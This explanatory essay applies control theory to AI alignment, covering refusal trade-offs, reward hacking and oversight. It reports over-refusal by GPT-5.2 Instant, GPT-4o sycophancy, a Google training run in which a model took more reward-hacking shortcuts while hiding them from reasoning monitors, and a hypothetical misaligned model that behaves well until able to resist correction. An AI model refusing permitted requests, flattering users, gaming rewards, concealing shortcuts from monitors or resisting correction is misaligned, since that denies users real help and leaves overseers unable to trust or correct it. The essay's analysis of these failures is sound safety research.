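Developers face a similar trade-off in deciding which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI said in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could sound preachy on sensitive topics. The company said GPT-5.3 Instant significantly reduced unnecessary refusals. In its example, a user wanted help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. The older model offered to explain the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target. The newer one asked for details such as the arrow's weight and started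 calculating.

A lower refusal rate can mean that a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or just that it answers more of both. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above a threshold. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
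|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Threshold of 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Threshold of 2, with harmful requests averaging 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The second version wrongly refuses fewer requests than the first but answers more harmful ones. The third version has better judgement. It reduces wrongful refusals by the same amount as the second, so only the rate of harmful requests answered can distinguish the two. A developer that alternated between the first and second versions would produce a real swing, with the two error rates moving in opposite directions each time.

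OpenAI's announcement gives percentages for factual errors but neither of these two rates. It also describes only one correction, in which OpenAI found GPT-5.2 Instant too cautious and loosened it. Refusals would have oscillated only if that caution was itself an overreaction to an earlier model that answered too readily, and OpenAI's published descriptions don't say it was.

Even a full set of refusal rates could mislead if the meaning of a refusal changed. In September 2025, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to favour "safe completion" over its previous refusal style, aiming to make responses near a safety boundary more helpful and open. This makes refusals harder to measure. One grader might count the archery answer as help because it included formulas, while another might count it as a refusal because it withheld what the user wanted. When a model adopts this style, the count of flat refusals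 could fall sharply even if users get no more help than before.

To compare versions properly, a developer would need to keep the test requests and grading rules fixed and report both error rates for every release. If it changed the grader, which is the sensor in this feedback loop, it would also need to regrade older versions, because otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in the model.

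### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The reasoning therefore serves as a sensor in the feedback loop, and the penalty damaged it.

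According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

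The table shows what this would mean for a model that began with 100 shortcuts, if the features of the solutions are a reliable guide to their number.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. The total number of terms fell by 61%, and the number per shortcut fell by about 69%. A reader who caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have found 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. On these figures, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth. The model seems to have used fewer or different words for the shortcuts it still mentioned.

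In the heated room, this would be like pointing the heater at the thermometer, so that the reading approaches 20 °C while the room stays cold. Turning the heater down would only slow the effect. The remedy is to stop the correction from acting on the sensor. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline. However, the run Google analysed was small and wasn't part of any production model, and it is unclear from the quoted passage whether the number of shortcuts also rose in the comparison run. The penalty may therefore have hidden the increase in shortcuts without causing it.

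Developers can also lack a sensor when they need one. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contained, but nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for that ability existed yet. Similarly, early use and user feedback in April 2025 revealed sycophancy that OpenAI's launch tests had missed.

### Steering a model through repeated changes

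Some alignment researchers want developers to design the loop between versions deliberately, mainly for models that keep learning after release or that eventually improve themselves over many rounds. If developers have only one chance to set such a system's values, they have to get them almost exactly right, because small errors could grow with each round. The researchers propose measuring the values repeatedly and correcting them along the way. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars, where engineers correct the course during the flight because no launch angle is precise enough to hit the planet.

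Suppose each round of self-improvement enlarges any deviation from the intended values by 10%. A deviation of 1 then becomes 117 after 50 rounds. Starting ten times closer to the target delays this by only 24 rounds. But if developers measure the deviation each round and apply a correction equal to 20% of it, the multiplier is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and only 0.5% of the deviation remains after 50 rounds. The starting point then matters much less, and the developers don't need to know exactly why the values drift.

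For the approach to work, developers need sensors, such as evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and methods for interpreting a network's internal workings. They also need a target and reliable ways to change the model, such as further training or direct intervention in its internal signals. Corrections must arrive before the system has changed again.

An AI system has an advantage over most machines because its developers can pause it. If they stop after every round to test and correct the system, the measurement is always current. In the example, a correction of 110% of the measured deviation removes it in one round if the measurement is current, but produces swings that grow by about 5% per round if the measurement is one round old. Pausing therefore makes it safe to correct more strongly. Advocates consider pausing practical if each round takes weeks or months, as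 it would if improvement required extensive retraining.

A pause is useful only if the tests can find the fault in the time available. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before the full release but had no launch test for sycophancy, so a longer wait with the same tests might not have helped. OpenAI also concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Tests during a short pause can miss effects that take months of use to appear.

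### Formal control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. The paper criticises the field because many studies test particular models without producing mathematical results that would apply to others, and because researchers rarely examine how different safety measures affect one another.

To address the second problem, Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom to society at the top. Training is the fifth layer, visible behaviour the sixth, and rewards and safety measures the eighth. For each layer, researchers would specify what they can measure, what they can change, and what the layers above may rely on. The GPT-4o update illustrates why this could help. OpenAI thinks that changes that each looked beneficial may have caused sycophancy when combined,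 which testing each change separately couldn't reveal.

Perrier's simplest mathematical example links the training layer to the behaviour layer:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + training noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + measurement noise

Here w is the list of the model's parameters, u is the developer's update, and y is a single measured behaviour, such as a toxicity score. The vector c describes how each parameter affects y. The developer aims to keep y close to a chosen target.

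A standard method called the linear-quadratic regulator calculates the best update. It balances the squared distance from the target against the squared size of the correction. For one parameter, if corrections have a cost weight of ρ, the best strategy is to remove the fraction

2 / (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))

of the deviation at each step. That is all of it at ρ = 0, half at ρ = 2 and a tenth at ρ = 90. The method thus derives a gain from stated costs, where OpenAI had to rely on judgement. With no delay and an accurate model, the fraction is never more than 1, so the loop doesn't overshoot.

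If the parameters' effects are uncertain or the measurement is noisy, a Kalman filter can estimate the system's true state by combining each new reading with a prediction, giving less weight to noisy readings. Perrier suggests using the two methods together.

The example is easy to solve because it assumes away most of what is difficult about AI models. The regulator penalises distance from a target set of parameters, but nobody knows which parameters would produce a well-behaved language model. The equations also assume that c is known and fixed, and that measurement errors average to zero. The errors in thumbs-up ratings don't average to zero if users systematically prefer agreement, and the filter would treat that preference as a real improvement.

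A single score also cannot detect every change in a model, because in these equations y responds only to changes along the direction c. In a model with a million parameters, training noise would accumulate in the other 999,999 independent directions without affecting the score. Adding scores would cover more directions, but only if they measured different things. For example, GPT-4o could still have become sycophantic with a toxicity score held exactly on target.

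### Objections and replies

Critics of both proposals point out that nobody agrees on the set point. Unlike a temperature, "good values" is not a number, and people disagree about what it should include. Advocates can reply that a controller doesn't need an exact point and could instead keep a system within a region that most people find acceptable. Some advocates think today's better models already start there. OpenAI's Model Spec suggests that a target can be written down but won't stay fixed, since the company revised it at least four times between September 2025 and August 2026. Feedback can follow a moving target if the target moves slowly compared with the corrections, but a sentence about respecting users' real-world relationships can't guide corrections until there is a test for whether a model follows it.

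The objection about sensors is harder to answer, because a controller's accuracy is limited by its measurements. Drift makes this worse in the earlier example. With the correction set at 20%, a constant measurement error of 1 makes the system settle 2 units from its target. Raising the correction to 110% reduces this to 1.1, but no stable setting brings it below 1. Feedback therefore needs an unbiased sensor, even though it removes the need for a very precise starting point.

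With a good sensor, developers could train the model directly on its readings, and some critics add that this would make control theory unnecessary. They are only partly right, because such training is itself a feedback loop, still subject to delay, noise and side effects. Many useful tests, such as weeks of observation by experts, are also far too slow to run at every training step. But control theory can't supply the missing measurement, as the critics say, and training on an imperfect one invites overoptimisation. Google's accident suggests that keeping some sensors out of the reward, so that corrections don't act on them, would be a partial safeguard.

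Other critics doubt that the changes will be gradual. Much of control theory describes systems in which small causes have small effects, at least near the set point. An AI system might instead gain an ability suddenly, or change its behaviour greatly after a small change to its parameters. A correction based on the previous round's trend would then be useless. Developers, unlike spacecraft engineers, can go back to the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works for a jump of any size, but only if a test detects the jump before the new system has done something irreversible.

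A system could also have the wrong goals from the beginning and behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Tests of its behaviour would then show no deviation for the controller to correct until the system became capable enough to resist correction. More frequent tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Developers would need to read the goals from the network itself, and advocates of feedback control accept that this probably requires major advances in interpretability.

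Perrier responds to the broader objection that such systems are too complicated for formal methods. Stochastic control, the branch of control theory that deals with random variation, aims to keep the probability of misbehaviour below a stated limit, not to guarantee that a system will never misbehave. Perrier argues that even a rough estimate of how much control developers have would be useful for assessing risk. That is reasonable for known faults with enough data. However, the estimate would cover only the kinds of error included in the equations, and before April 2025 OpenAI's launch tests had no measure of sycophancy to include.
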